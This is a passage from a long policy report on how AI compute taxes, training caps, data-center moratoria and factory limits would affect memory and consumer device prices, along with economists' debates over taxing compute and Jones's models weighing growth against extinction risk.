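The price has to fall until they want to buy the extra memory. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises purchases by about 0.5%. If the supply to other buyers grows by a fraction *s* and the elasticity is *e*, the new price as a share of the old one is:

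(1 + *s*)^(−1/*e*)

A 20% cut (*s* = 0.2) lowers the price of memory by 31% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 17% at an elasticity of 1. The result is sensitive to AI's share of capacity. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut would lower the price by 22% if AI used 40% of memory and by 41% if it used 60%.

Final training runs account for much less of AI's memory use. If research uses half of AI compute, and final training runs use 10% of research compute, stopping every final run would free up 5% of AI's memory. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price of memory would then fall by about 9%.

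That is probably too high, because frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-resourced frontier developers, published in September, total 6.1 million, or 38%.

Research may use more than half of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so research was 60% of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. If research takes 60% of compute, and final runs take roughly 10% of research spending, as Denain and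 Wu found at OpenAI, the final runs of frontier models use about 2.3% of the world's AI compute. If final runs instead take 22.6% of research spending, as at MiniMax, they use about 5%.

| Elasticity of demand | Price fall if AI uses 20% less memory | If final runs stop and were 5% of AI compute | If final runs stop and were 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 22% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 9% | 4% |
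| 1.0 | 17% | 5% | 2% |

The table includes an elasticity of 0.2 because buyers have responded weakly to the shortage so far. Phone makers shipped 22% fewer phones in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while ordinary DRAM became about five times as expensive. If each phone contained as much memory as before, the elasticity was about 0.15. It was probably somewhat higher, since many phones would otherwise have gained memory and some manufacturers were still paying older, lower prices. Demand becomes more elastic over time as companies redesign their products.

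Limits on AI look more attractive to shoppers when elasticity is low, because a smaller cut in AI's memory use would reverse a price rise. At an elasticity of 0.2, reversing a fivefold rise would require other buyers to get 38% more memory, so AI would have to use 38% less. At 0.5, they would have to get 124% more, and that extra memory is more than AI's total use in this example.

Device prices would fall by much less than memory prices. At the average DRAM price of late 2026, a 31% cut would save $19 on a phone with 4 gigabytes of memory and $56 on one with 12. At September's chip price, the memory for a 32-gigabyte PC would cost about $235 less. Buyers would get these savings only if manufacturers and shops passed them on in full.

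The calculation also assumes that AI companies end up using 20% less memory. A tax might make them want 20% less at today's price, but their cut would shrink as memory became cheaper. If both groups had an elasticity of 0.5, AI companies' use would fall by only 11% and the price by 19%.

### Caps on training runs

The numbers for training runs apply only if developers stop buying the chips they no longer need for training. They have little reason to stop while customers are waiting. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A developer that had to cancel a training run could use the chips for inference the next day, and its orders for memory might not change.

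The chips the AI industry already owns wouldn't help shoppers either, because an AI chip's HBM is in the same package as the processor and nobody can take it out and put it in a laptop. Any benefit has to come from the industry buying less new hardware. The world's AI capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so the industry adds 2.3% in about a week.

A limit on all research compute would affect more chips. Halving the five developers' research compute would release about 11% of AI compute. If nobody else used those chips, memory prices would fall by 19%, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. But the AI Futures Project's rule for dividing a company's compute is designed to send most of it to customers, which would do little to lower memory prices.

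A very strict cap could have a larger effect by reducing investment. Companies are building data centers partly because they expect future models to be far more useful than current ones. If MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP removed that prospect for decades, investors might cancel many of those projects, and AI's demand for memory could fall by much more than the share used in training. Existing models would still be legal, though, and companies could keep expanding their use. Nobody knows how much of the planned construction depends on better models.

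### Taxes and moratoria

A tax on AI computing covers inference as well as training, so developers can't avoid it by moving chips from one to the other. In the earlier rental market example, a 50% higher price reduced the number of chips developers wanted by a fifth. If a 50% tax also cut AI's use of memory by a fifth, it would produce the 31% fall in the first column of the table.

Shoppers might never see prices fall by that much, because AI demand would keep growing. If the largest cloud companies' memory purchases grew by 50% in 2027, as fast as TrendForce expects their capital spending to grow, that growth would cancel out a 20% cut in less than seven months. Memory would still be cheaper than it would have been without the tax, but someone comparing laptop prices with last year's might conclude that the tax had failed.

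A tax on data center chips could also make gaming graphics cards more expensive. Small AI developers and hobbyists already buy these cards to run models, and more would do so if the cards were exempt from the tax. At peak speed, Nvidia's RTX 5090 performs about 42% as many operations a second as an H100, and even at nearly $5,000 it costs much less per operation. But it has less memory (32 gigabytes, compared with 80) and exchanges data with other cards much more slowly, which limits its use for large models. In November, *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) was pessimistic about graphics card prices even without such a tax.

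A national data center moratorium could reduce memory demand much more than a moderate tax, because companies would have few places to install new equipment. If it halved AI's use of memory, other buyers would have 50% more memory and the price would fall by 56% at an elasticity of 0.5. A moratorium in one state would mostly move construction, so the same memory would go into a data center in Texas instead of New York.

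### Limits on factories

The effect of restricting production depends on which factories the restriction covers. If governments cut world output of all types of memory by 10%, AI companies and phone makers would compete for what was left. The price would rise by 23% if both had a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, and by 69% if it were 0.2. A limit on sales of lithography machines could reduce memory output in this way, because memory makers also use ASML's machines.

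A limit on HBM alone would free wafer capacity for ordinary DRAM. HBM needs three times as much capacity per gigabyte, so the 80 gigabytes in an H100 use capacity that could have produced 240 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 20 high-end phones. Some of the freed capacity would go to memory for ordinary servers, however, since AI companies also buy large amounts of DRAM.

Restricting AI processors at TSMC would reduce demand for HBM in the same way. It could also make consumer processors cheaper, but only if the law let TSMC use the freed production lines to make them. A general limit on advanced chips would raise the price of phones, because some of the same factories make their processors.

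### How long would shoppers wait?

AI companies have already committed to buying enormous amounts of hardware. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes that company's plans, and Downing counts $800 billion in its chip contracts. *Memory price surge begins to cool as consumers hit affordability limit* (Uko, 2026) reports that many cloud companies also have long-term agreements for memory. A company whose data center became illegal might still have to accept the memory it had ordered, or pay to cancel. It could resell some of that memory, but server modules generally don't fit ordinary PCs.

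Memory makers would also need time to change what they produce. A wafer spends around three months in the factory, and converting a production line from HBM to ordinary DRAM takes months more work and testing. Phone makers would then use up their stocks of expensive memory first.

The fall in AI stocks in autumn 2026 shows how slowly financial trouble affects retail prices. By November 20, the Nasdaq had fallen 18% from its October record and Nvidia had lost about $2.7 trillion in value. But according to *AI Stock Crash* (Petrov, 2026), memory and graphics card prices kept rising through November, except for wholesale spot prices for flash. Share prices reflect investors' expectations for later years, while memory prices depend on current orders and inventories. A new law limiting AI compute might affect share prices immediately and phone prices a year later.

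The memory glut after the pandemic is a better guide to what happens when demand falls. PC and phone sales dropped in 2022, and the contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell from $4.10 in September 2021 to $1.30 in September 2023. So memory can become much cheaper when a large group of buyers buys less, but the fall took about two years.

It also led manufacturers to produce less. Micron started about 20% fewer wafers, SK Hynix cut its planned investment by more than half, and prices began to recover in late 2023. Manufacturers could react similarly to a limit on AI. If they canceled factories that would have added 20% to world memory capacity, and half of that added output would have gone to AI, other buyers would lose as much memory as they had gained from a 20% cut in AI's use. The limit would leave them better off for only a year or two.

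Prices adjusted faster when cryptocurrency mining on graphics cards ended. Nvidia's RTX 3080 had a list price of $699, but miners and gamers paid more than twice that for second-hand cards in 2021. Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, and in September Ethereum, the main currency people mined on graphics cards, stopped using mining. By the end of the year, used RTX 3080s cost less than the list price.

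Miners used the same cards as gamers and could resell them, which AI companies can't do with most of their hardware. Even so, gamers didn't get all the benefit, since Nvidia introduced the next card in the series, the RTX 4080, at $1,199 that November. Phone and PC makers could also keep part of any savings on memory, especially after several years of low profits. Hunt (2026) warns in *RAM supplies falter, PC sales drop, and profits keep rising* that PC prices may never return to what buyers once considered normal.

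TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reports a more hopeful forecast from an analyst, who predicts that memory could eventually return to its price before the AI boom. If so, a government that wanted to help shoppers would have to act quickly. A law passed in mid-2027 that took effect 18 months later would start around the end of 2028, when important new factories should already be operating.

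### Would the limits cover gaming PCs?

Most proposals are meant to leave consumer devices unrestricted. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would limit any one unmonitored place to the equivalent of 16 H100s. Measured by peak speed, that is about 37 RTX 5090s, which would currently cost about $185,000 in total. A gamer with one card would be far below the limit. An animation studio or a university laboratory might exceed it, depending on which graphics cards the treaty's technical body counted as AI chips.

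At 40% of its peak speed, a single RTX 5090 would also need nearly two years to perform 10^22 FLOP, the treaty's threshold for monitored training.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario includes Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China to track AI chips from the factory to the data center. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends the plan in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* against critics who fear it would affect their own computers. He guesses that the rules would raise the price of AI chips by "a few percent" and says nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop.

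Consumer devices are poor substitutes for AI chips because they have little memory and slow connections. Alexander writes that the largest successful training run spread across different locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which even a government would struggle to use secretly.

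If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, Plan A might cap the number of devices sold and let manufacturers trade permits, or require chips that can't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach this point in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if advanced AI causes an economic boom. Until redesigned chips made the limit unnecessary, buyers would pay a tax rather than apply for a license.

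That tax might be large. If people wanted 20% more devices than the cap allowed, the tax would have to raise prices by 20% if the price elasticity of demand were 1, or by 44% if it were 0.5. A policy that freed memory for consumers could therefore still make their devices more expensive.

### What happened to gaming cards before

Export controls have already affected gamers. In October 2023, the United States began restricting exports to China of any chip that scored at least 4,800 for total processing performance, the measure the 2026 rental rule also uses. The rules exempted most chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centers, but only if they scored below 4,800. The restrictions therefore covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, then the fastest gaming card, which scored about 5,300.

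The card's price jumped in China, and workshops there took imported cards apart and rebuilt them with coolers suited to servers. Within about two months, Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower version for the Chinese market that scored about 4,700. Most gamers would barely notice the difference. The episode shows that a product designed for games can be useful enough for AI to fall under an AI rule.

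For the next generation, Nvidia made a card that was worse mainly at AI. The RTX 5090 D has as many graphics cores as the ordinary version but performs AI operations about 29% more slowly, which again kept it just under the threshold. So manufacturers can partly separate graphics from AI, but separating them completely is much harder because both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers, and many games now use AI to sharpen their images.

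Software locks have a poor record. In February 2021, Nvidia released a graphics card that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Weeks later, Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the restriction. By May 2022, programmers had found ways to restore full mining speed on most of the restricted cards. An owner who wanted to train a dangerous model would have at least as much reason to defeat a lock, and the government couldn't fix the problem without recalling millions of cards.

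### Better methods move the line

The boundary between AI chips and consumer chips also depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, a training run that would take 16 H100s five years today would take them 18 days two years from now. If it fell threefold a year, the same run would take them almost seven months.

To keep such a project as slow as it is today, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit. After two years at the threefold annual rate, the limit would be about 1.8 H100s, or four RTX 5090s. At the tenfold rate, it would be less than half of one RTX 5090, and the rule would cover ordinary gaming PCs. Plan A's figure would shrink too. If a model needs 5–10% of the world's devices today, it would need 0.05–0.1% after two years of improving tenfold a year.

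If MIRI's proposed ban on research worked, the compute limit could stay where it was. But inspectors would enforce the list of approved methods only in monitored training runs, and MIRI acknowledges that unmonitored chips would remain a problem. Plan A would require companies to publish their training methods so that no company gets too far ahead, but this would also give the latest methods to anyone with a hidden cluster.

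Governments would need to lower the limit only when better methods let a small cluster produce something dangerous. A home-trained model's capabilities may also matter less if everyone else has better defenses by then.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so this boundary could disappear earlier. Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, partly because people can run open models on personal computers. If a government decided one of those models was too dangerous to use, it would have to restrict the software or the computers. Plan A and MIRI's treaty are both meant to avoid that situation.

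### Few people campaign on phone prices

Few politicians or AI safety advocates cite cheaper phones and computers as a reason to limit AI. Supporters of data center moratoria talk mostly about electricity bills, water, jobs and the power of technology companies, while supporters of training caps talk about catastrophe. Consumer hardware comes up more often as an objection, from people who fear losing the right to own a powerful computer.

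Some advocates would give households money instead. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would fund a citizens' dividend with the proceeds of trading compute permits, in a future where few Americans still have jobs. The dividend could compensate people for more expensive devices, but it is mainly a response to unemployment.

The price argument is a poor fit for some proposals. It is a reason to reduce AI's total use of memory, including harmless uses in hospitals and offices, while most safety advocates care more about frontier research than about how many people use a chatbot. The argument could also lose its appeal when new memory factories open, perhaps in 2028, and a treaty meant to last for decades would need supporters who still wanted it after laptops became cheap again.

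## What do economists say against taxing or capping compute?

Many economists think a compute tax would be a poor way to do almost anything except slow AI down. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) makes this argument in the most detail. Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, wrote it in June, when the idea of a compute tax was spreading quickly. The politician Andrew Yang was promoting the tax, and Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, had told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation."

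Albrecht agrees that a compute tax would slow automation and might make sense for someone who just wants less AI. But he objects that it would shrink the economy more than other taxes that raise the same revenue. Most of his argument also applies to caps, because limiting compute raises its effective cost, as a tax does. He describes a ban on data centers as an extreme tax on compute.

### Why economists prefer not to tax inputs

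In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people consume but not what businesses use to produce it. Suppose a hospital can have a batch of scans read with $100 worth of computing or $120 worth of other resources. A 50% compute tax raises the price of computing to $150, so the hospital chooses the other method. The country uses $20 more in resources to get the same result, and the government collects no tax. A tax on the finished service wouldn't have changed which method the hospital chose.

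The result assumes that markets are competitive, that the government can freely tax each kind of consumption and work, and that businesses keep no untaxed excess profits. It also leaves out harm to third parties, or assumes that another policy already makes businesses pay for it.

Albrecht points out that compute is becoming an input to almost everything, including drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. He compares the tax to a tariff on car parts, where he says 10% can compound into 30% on the finished car. But a compute tax would compound like this only if the government taxed the same computing at several stages or if each seller added a percentage markup. Otherwise, if computing makes up 20% of a product's cost, a 50% compute tax raises the total by 10%.

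### Harms and benefits that the price leaves out

The main reply is that compute may harm people who neither buy nor sell it, which economists call a negative externality. In 1920, Arthur Pigou argued that the government should tax an activity by the amount of harm that one more unit of it does to others. Diamond and Mirrlees' result doesn't conflict with this, because their argument for leaving inputs untaxed assumes that the market price already reflects an input's full cost.

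In the earlier rental market, developers want 100,000 chips at $2 an hour and 80,000 at $3. Suppose cloud companies can supply any number at $2 and the government adds a $1 tax. Developers stop renting 20,000 chips, which were worth an average of $2.50 an hour to them but cost only $2 to provide, so the loss is $10,000 an hour. The $80,000 an hour that the government collects isn't a loss, because it can spend the money or return it.

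| Effect of each chip-hour on other people | Net effect of the $1 tax, per hour | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 loss | No tax |
| $1 of harm | $10,000 gain | $1 tax |
| $0.40 of benefit | $18,000 loss | $0.40 subsidy |

Albrecht thinks the last row could be right. Companies that make chips or train models learn how to do it more cheaply, and others benefit from what they learn. AI may also be a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, that leads to inventions its makers didn't anticipate and don't profit from. But he admits that Nvidia may keep nearly all the gains from its own experience, in which case they aren't an externality. He doesn't think anyone knows enough to design a good subsidy, and he distrusts externality arguments in general because people can just assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone.

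But that uncertainty doesn't make zero the right tax. Compute can also do both harm and good. If each chip-hour did $1 of harm and $0.40 of good, the best tax would be $0.60. Spillovers that spread useful knowledge can also spread dangerous capabilities. When one developer's research helps its rivals train better models, whether that is a benefit depends on what the models can do.

The harm and the benefit may also come from different uses of compute, so Pigou's argument supports a tax on dangerous frontier research much better than a tax on every chip. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tries to match taxes to particular harms, which it finds earlier research on AI taxes hadn't done systematically. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel make a similar complaint about politicians in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, writing that the debate jumped to "which tax?" before settling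 what lawmakers wanted a tax to achieve.

### Slowing automation to protect workers

Johnson's aim is to slow job losses, and some economic models support this. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz find that a government that can't easily compensate workers who lose out does better by discouraging technology that replaces workers and encouraging technology that makes them more productive. This policy departs from Diamond and Mirrlees' rule because it gives up some output to keep wages higher. It stops working once labor has lost most of its value, because by then no technology that companies could adopt would raise wages much.

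Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find a different threshold. In their model of manual workers, cognitive workers, ordinary machines and AI, the government should begin taxing AI when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. That could happen once AI can replace people in enough cognitive tasks. On this view, taxing AI could be a mistake now but make sense in a few years.

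Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and do little to protect workers. Albrecht expects much of the tax burden to fall on workers, because they earn less when their employers invest less in equipment.

### Should governments tax capital at all?

Albrecht's other theoretical argument is that governments shouldn't tax AI chips and data centers because they are capital. He relies on models that Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley published in 1985 and 1986, which imply that the tax on income from capital should eventually fall to zero.

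The reason is that such a tax compounds. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and the government takes 30% of that, leaving 3.5%. After 10 years, $100 grows to $141 instead of $163. After 40 years, it grows to $396 instead of $704. The tax makes spending in 40 years about 78% more expensive relative to spending today, so people save and invest less. Over time, workers have fewer and worse machines, and their wages fall.

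Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning reexamined both models in a 2020 paper and found that the conclusion often doesn't follow. In Judd's model, the result depends on how savers react when they expect lower returns. If they save more to make up for the lost income, the best long-run tax is positive and significant. If they save less, the tax falls to zero, but this may take centuries of high rates. Chamley's model limits how high the tax can go, and Straub and Werning found cases in which the government should keep it at that limit forever.

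Advanced AI might further weaken the case against capital taxes. In a dispute with Albrecht described on TaxProf Blog, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced robots and AI would no longer need human workers to be productive. If so, workers wouldn't lose much when companies bought fewer machines, and a tax on the machines could pay for benefits. Albrecht replies that the usual argument against capital taxes holds until robots have completely replaced human workers. He adds that if companies can easily move or replace their machines, more of the tax will fall on workers instead of owners.

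This doesn't settle whether to tax compute for safety, because Chamley and Judd studied permanent taxes that raise money and treated the lost investment as a harm. A safety tax might last only for the most dangerous years, and its purpose would be to reduce investment in frontier training.

### Taxing the machines or what they produce

Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish between taxing compute itself, meaning chips and data centers, and taxing the services it produces. In *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), they compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." They are more favorable to taxing AI services that people buy for themselves, such as chatbot subscriptions. Businesses would be exempt, so the tax would work like a sales tax and wouldn't raise production costs. Albrecht thinks such a tax shouldn't be called a compute tax. Korinek has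 an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but the company had no say in the analysis.

Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), describes two stages. In the first, AI replaces much human labor, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments can no longer rely on taxing wages, so they tax consumption instead. Korinek and Lockwood prove that in their model, replacing a tax on ordinary capital income with a higher consumption tax can leave everyone at least as well off.

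The proof assumes that people respond to a capital tax in the same proportion whatever their wealth, that differences in their earning power stay constant over time, and that everyone can borrow. However, if tax evasion or other practical problems limit how high a consumption tax can go, the government should also tax capital once wages have disappeared. Introducing a small capital tax does very little damage to saving but still moves money from rich to poor.

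In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest nearly everything they earn, leaving little human consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government to someone harvesting a growing forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If people are less willing to postpone consumption and the capital grows 20% a year before tax, the best rate rises to about 11%.

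Even this tax might not slow training much. At the 2025 price of about $31,000, a 4% annual tax on an H100 would be roughly $1,250 a year, or 14 cents an hour. That is about 5% of the October 2026 rental price.

The paper's advice against compute taxes in the first stage is weaker evidence against a safety tax than it may appear. According to a footnote, the paper studies taxes only as a way to raise revenue and leaves out social harms and existential risk. Elsewhere, it lists taxing negative externalities among the standard lessons of public finance.

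Economists also support taxing economic rents, meaning profits above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. If Nvidia earns such profits, a well-designed tax could take a large share of them without raising the price of its chips, so it wouldn't discourage anyone from training a model.

### How much money would a compute tax raise?

Korinek takes job losses from AI seriously but doubts that a compute tax could pay for them. Albrecht quotes him as saying that the tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making a significant difference.

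A compute tax could raise a large sum, though it would be small compared with the federal budget. *Data Centers* (Collyns 2026) reports that the five largest cloud companies are spending about $800 billion on data centers in 2026. If they didn't cut back, a 10% tax on that spending would raise $80 billion, or about $235 for each American. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost around $3.2 trillion a year, which would require a 400% tax. The tax base is growing, though, and Collyns cites a projection that American data centers will cost around $10 trillion by 2032.

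Higher tax rates also waste more for each dollar they raise. In the rental market example, a tax of 50 cents an hour raises $45,000 an hour and causes a loss of $2,500, before counting any effects on other people. Doubling the tax to $1 raises only $80,000 but quadruples the loss to $10,000. Albrecht therefore prefers taxes with a broad base and a low rate.

A safety tax can succeed even if it raises little revenue. If demand kept falling along the same straight line, the government would collect the most money from a tax of $2.50 an hour, which would cut the number of chips from 100,000 to 50,000. Any higher tax would bring in less, so a government that depended on the money might hesitate to increase the tax when the danger grew.

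### What counts as compute?

A law would have to define which computing it taxes. Albrecht asks whether it would cover a chip rendering a video game, a laptop running code or a phone correcting someone's spelling, and whether the answer would change if the work happened in the cloud. Companies could escape a narrow definition by relabeling their work, while a broad one would cover everything with a processor. Any exemption, for example for medicine, climate research or national security, would attract lobbyists.

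Similar problems affect other AI taxes. An expert in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks what counts as one robot or one token. AI companies divide text into tokens differently, so a flat tax per token could charge one company twice as much as another for the same sentence.

The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin tells Bloomberg Government that AI doesn't stop ordinary taxes on income and consumption from working. Albrecht likes consumption taxes because the tax office doesn't need to know whether a person or a machine made the product. But that neutrality is a disadvantage for a government that specifically wants less frontier training.

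Defining what to tax is less of a problem for hardware than Albrecht suggests. US export rules already identify restricted chips by their processing performance and whether they are for data centers. A tax could use the same criteria and exempt phones and laptops. Manufacturers would probably design chips just below the threshold, as Nvidia did for China, so officials would have to keep updating it. A tax on research alone would be much harder to define because a company can use the same chips for research and, an hour later, to serve customers.

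### Would training move abroad?

Training can move abroad more easily than most industries can. A 50% tax on the $660 million run in the earlier example would cost $330 million, and a developer could avoid it by renting chips in another country and sending the data there. Albrecht expects an American tax to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere with cheap electricity and low taxes, and Ostertag warns that investment would go abroad too. A tax meant to improve safety might then move the most dangerous work to places with less oversight.

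Inference is harder to move than training. Collyns explains that many AI services need data centers near their users to respond quickly, and cites Deloitte's estimate that inference accounts for about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023. That suggests much of the industry would stay in the United States, but mostly the inference work, which worries safety advocates less than training does.

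One answer is to tax AI where people use it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on inference at the point of sale, which a company would owe wherever it kept its chips. This could work well for raising money but, like other taxes on the tokens companies sell, it wouldn't cover training.

Governments could instead tax companies on all the compute they use worldwide, or collect the tax from chipmakers before the chips leave the factory. Nvidia is an American company and supplies most of the world's AI computing, so the United States could do a lot alone. It could also refuse to export chips to countries without a similar tax, as Sanders' moratorium bill would do for countries without comparable laws. In the short term, the number of suitable data centers elsewhere would limit developers. Over several years, they could build more,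 and foreign chipmakers would have a good reason to compete with Nvidia. An international agreement would be more reliable, and Korinek and Lockwood recommend coordinating taxes on AI services internationally.

### The subsidies that already exist

One tax break that a government could end favors debt. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that US law subsidizes corporate borrowing for AI data centers and that the added debt makes the financial system riskier. Korinek and Lockwood explain that companies can deduct the cost of equipment early and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it. Together, these deductions can push the effective tax rate below zero.

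Suppose a profitable cloud company borrows $100 million at 5% and buys chips that bring in $105 million a year later and are then worthless. Without taxes, it would break even. If it can deduct the full $100 million immediately, it saves $21 million in tax on its other profits at the 21% federal rate. A year later, it earns $105 million, deducts $5 million in interest and pays $21 million in tax on the remaining $100 million. The government has in effect lent it $21 million for a year without interest, which is worth about $1 million and makes a break-even investment profitable.

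The benefit is larger for equipment that lasts longer, but ending it still wouldn't slow training much. If the company had to spread the deduction over five years, the tax savings would be worth about $18 million today instead of $21 million, and the chips would have to earn about 3.6% more before tax to break even. By the earlier formula, a 3.6% price increase would delay a given capability by about 12 days if the compute it needs falls threefold a year. Also ending the deduction for interest would add to the cost.

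In *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (2026), Michel argues that sales tax exemptions for business purchases make the tax system more neutral. This follows Diamond and Mirrlees' reasoning against taxing inputs, since equipment is an input. The argument is less convincing where a state exempts data centers but taxes the equipment that other businesses buy.

The US tax system also favors machines over workers. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives an effective tax rate of 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2020 that this bias leads companies to automate jobs that machines do no better than people. Albrecht is sympathetic to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's suggestion to fix the imbalance before adding a new tax on machines.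 But lowering taxes on workers would not change the cost of training AI, and Albrecht's objection to taxing capital would apply to raising taxes on machines.

### Weighing growth against extinction

Economists have also tried to calculate how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with a simple rule. Each year of AI development raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* and has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, development should continue as long as:

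*g* > *δ* × *v*

American policymakers usually value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year, so *v* is about 6. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the expected loss equals 6% of consumption, and development should continue. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and development should stop immediately. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

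Even at 1%, development shouldn't continue forever, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. It should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, the number economists use to represent how quickly additional consumption loses its appeal. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. Society should then continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a 33% total risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, consumption can provide only a limited amount of welfare, however much it grows. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk.

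The rule also implies that richer countries should be more cautious than poorer ones, because *v* is higher for people who consume a lot.

A second model treats the danger as a single gamble. It compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with 10% growth from AI, and sets the normal death rate at 1% a year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking:

| *γ* | If AI only speeds up growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
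|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Cures for disease greatly raise the acceptable risk because longer lives directly offset the risk of shorter ones. More money doesn't offset that risk in the same way. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the acceptable risk would be only 7.1% when *γ* is 2 and death rates stay the same.

In this infinite-consumption case, caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. The 91% figure partly reflects faster population growth, since the model holds the birth rate constant.

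These calculations compare using AI with giving it up, but compute limits are meant to provide a third choice. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. A later blog post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model and adds the option to pause. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing is best under some assumptions.

The growth assumption is also generous. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI's economic benefits may arrive slowly because people will still have to do some essential tasks, and these will slow everything else. The dangers could arrive sooner, since an AI that was superhuman only at programming could help someone attack the financial system. If AI raised consumption by 5% a year instead of 10%, even a 1% yearly risk would be too high under the simple rule.

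In other work, Jones assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts the best level of spending at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years under its main assumptions, without counting future generations. The average across simulations with varied assumptions is over 8%.

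The main assumptions are that the total risk is 1%, that spending could eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Nobody knows how effective the spending would be. With the other assumptions unchanged, the formula's recommended spending is zero if the total risk is below about 0.24%.

Jones, who thinks AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, has suggested a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Spending 1% of US GDP on safety would take nearly $300 billion a year. A 50% tax on this year's $800 billion of data center spending would raise about $320 billion if companies cut that spending by a fifth.

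## Would costlier training leave AI to a few rich companies?

Limits on training are easier to enforce when only a few companies can train frontier models, but critics fear that limits would keep the number small. Belfield expects regulators to focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies and finds the AI supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the concentration itself. He considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize," according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

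### A leader and a start-up under the same rule

Suppose a leading developer spends $10 billion a year on research compute and a start-up spends $100 million. A 100% tax doubles the price for both. If neither can raise more money, each buys half as much as before, and the leader still has 100 times as much compute. The gap widens only if the leader can find money that the start-up can't. The table compares this tax with other rules, valuing the compute at its price before tax:

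| Rule | Leader's compute | Start-up's compute | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10 billion | $100 million | 100-fold |
| 100% tax, both budgets fixed | $5 billion | $50 million | 100-fold |
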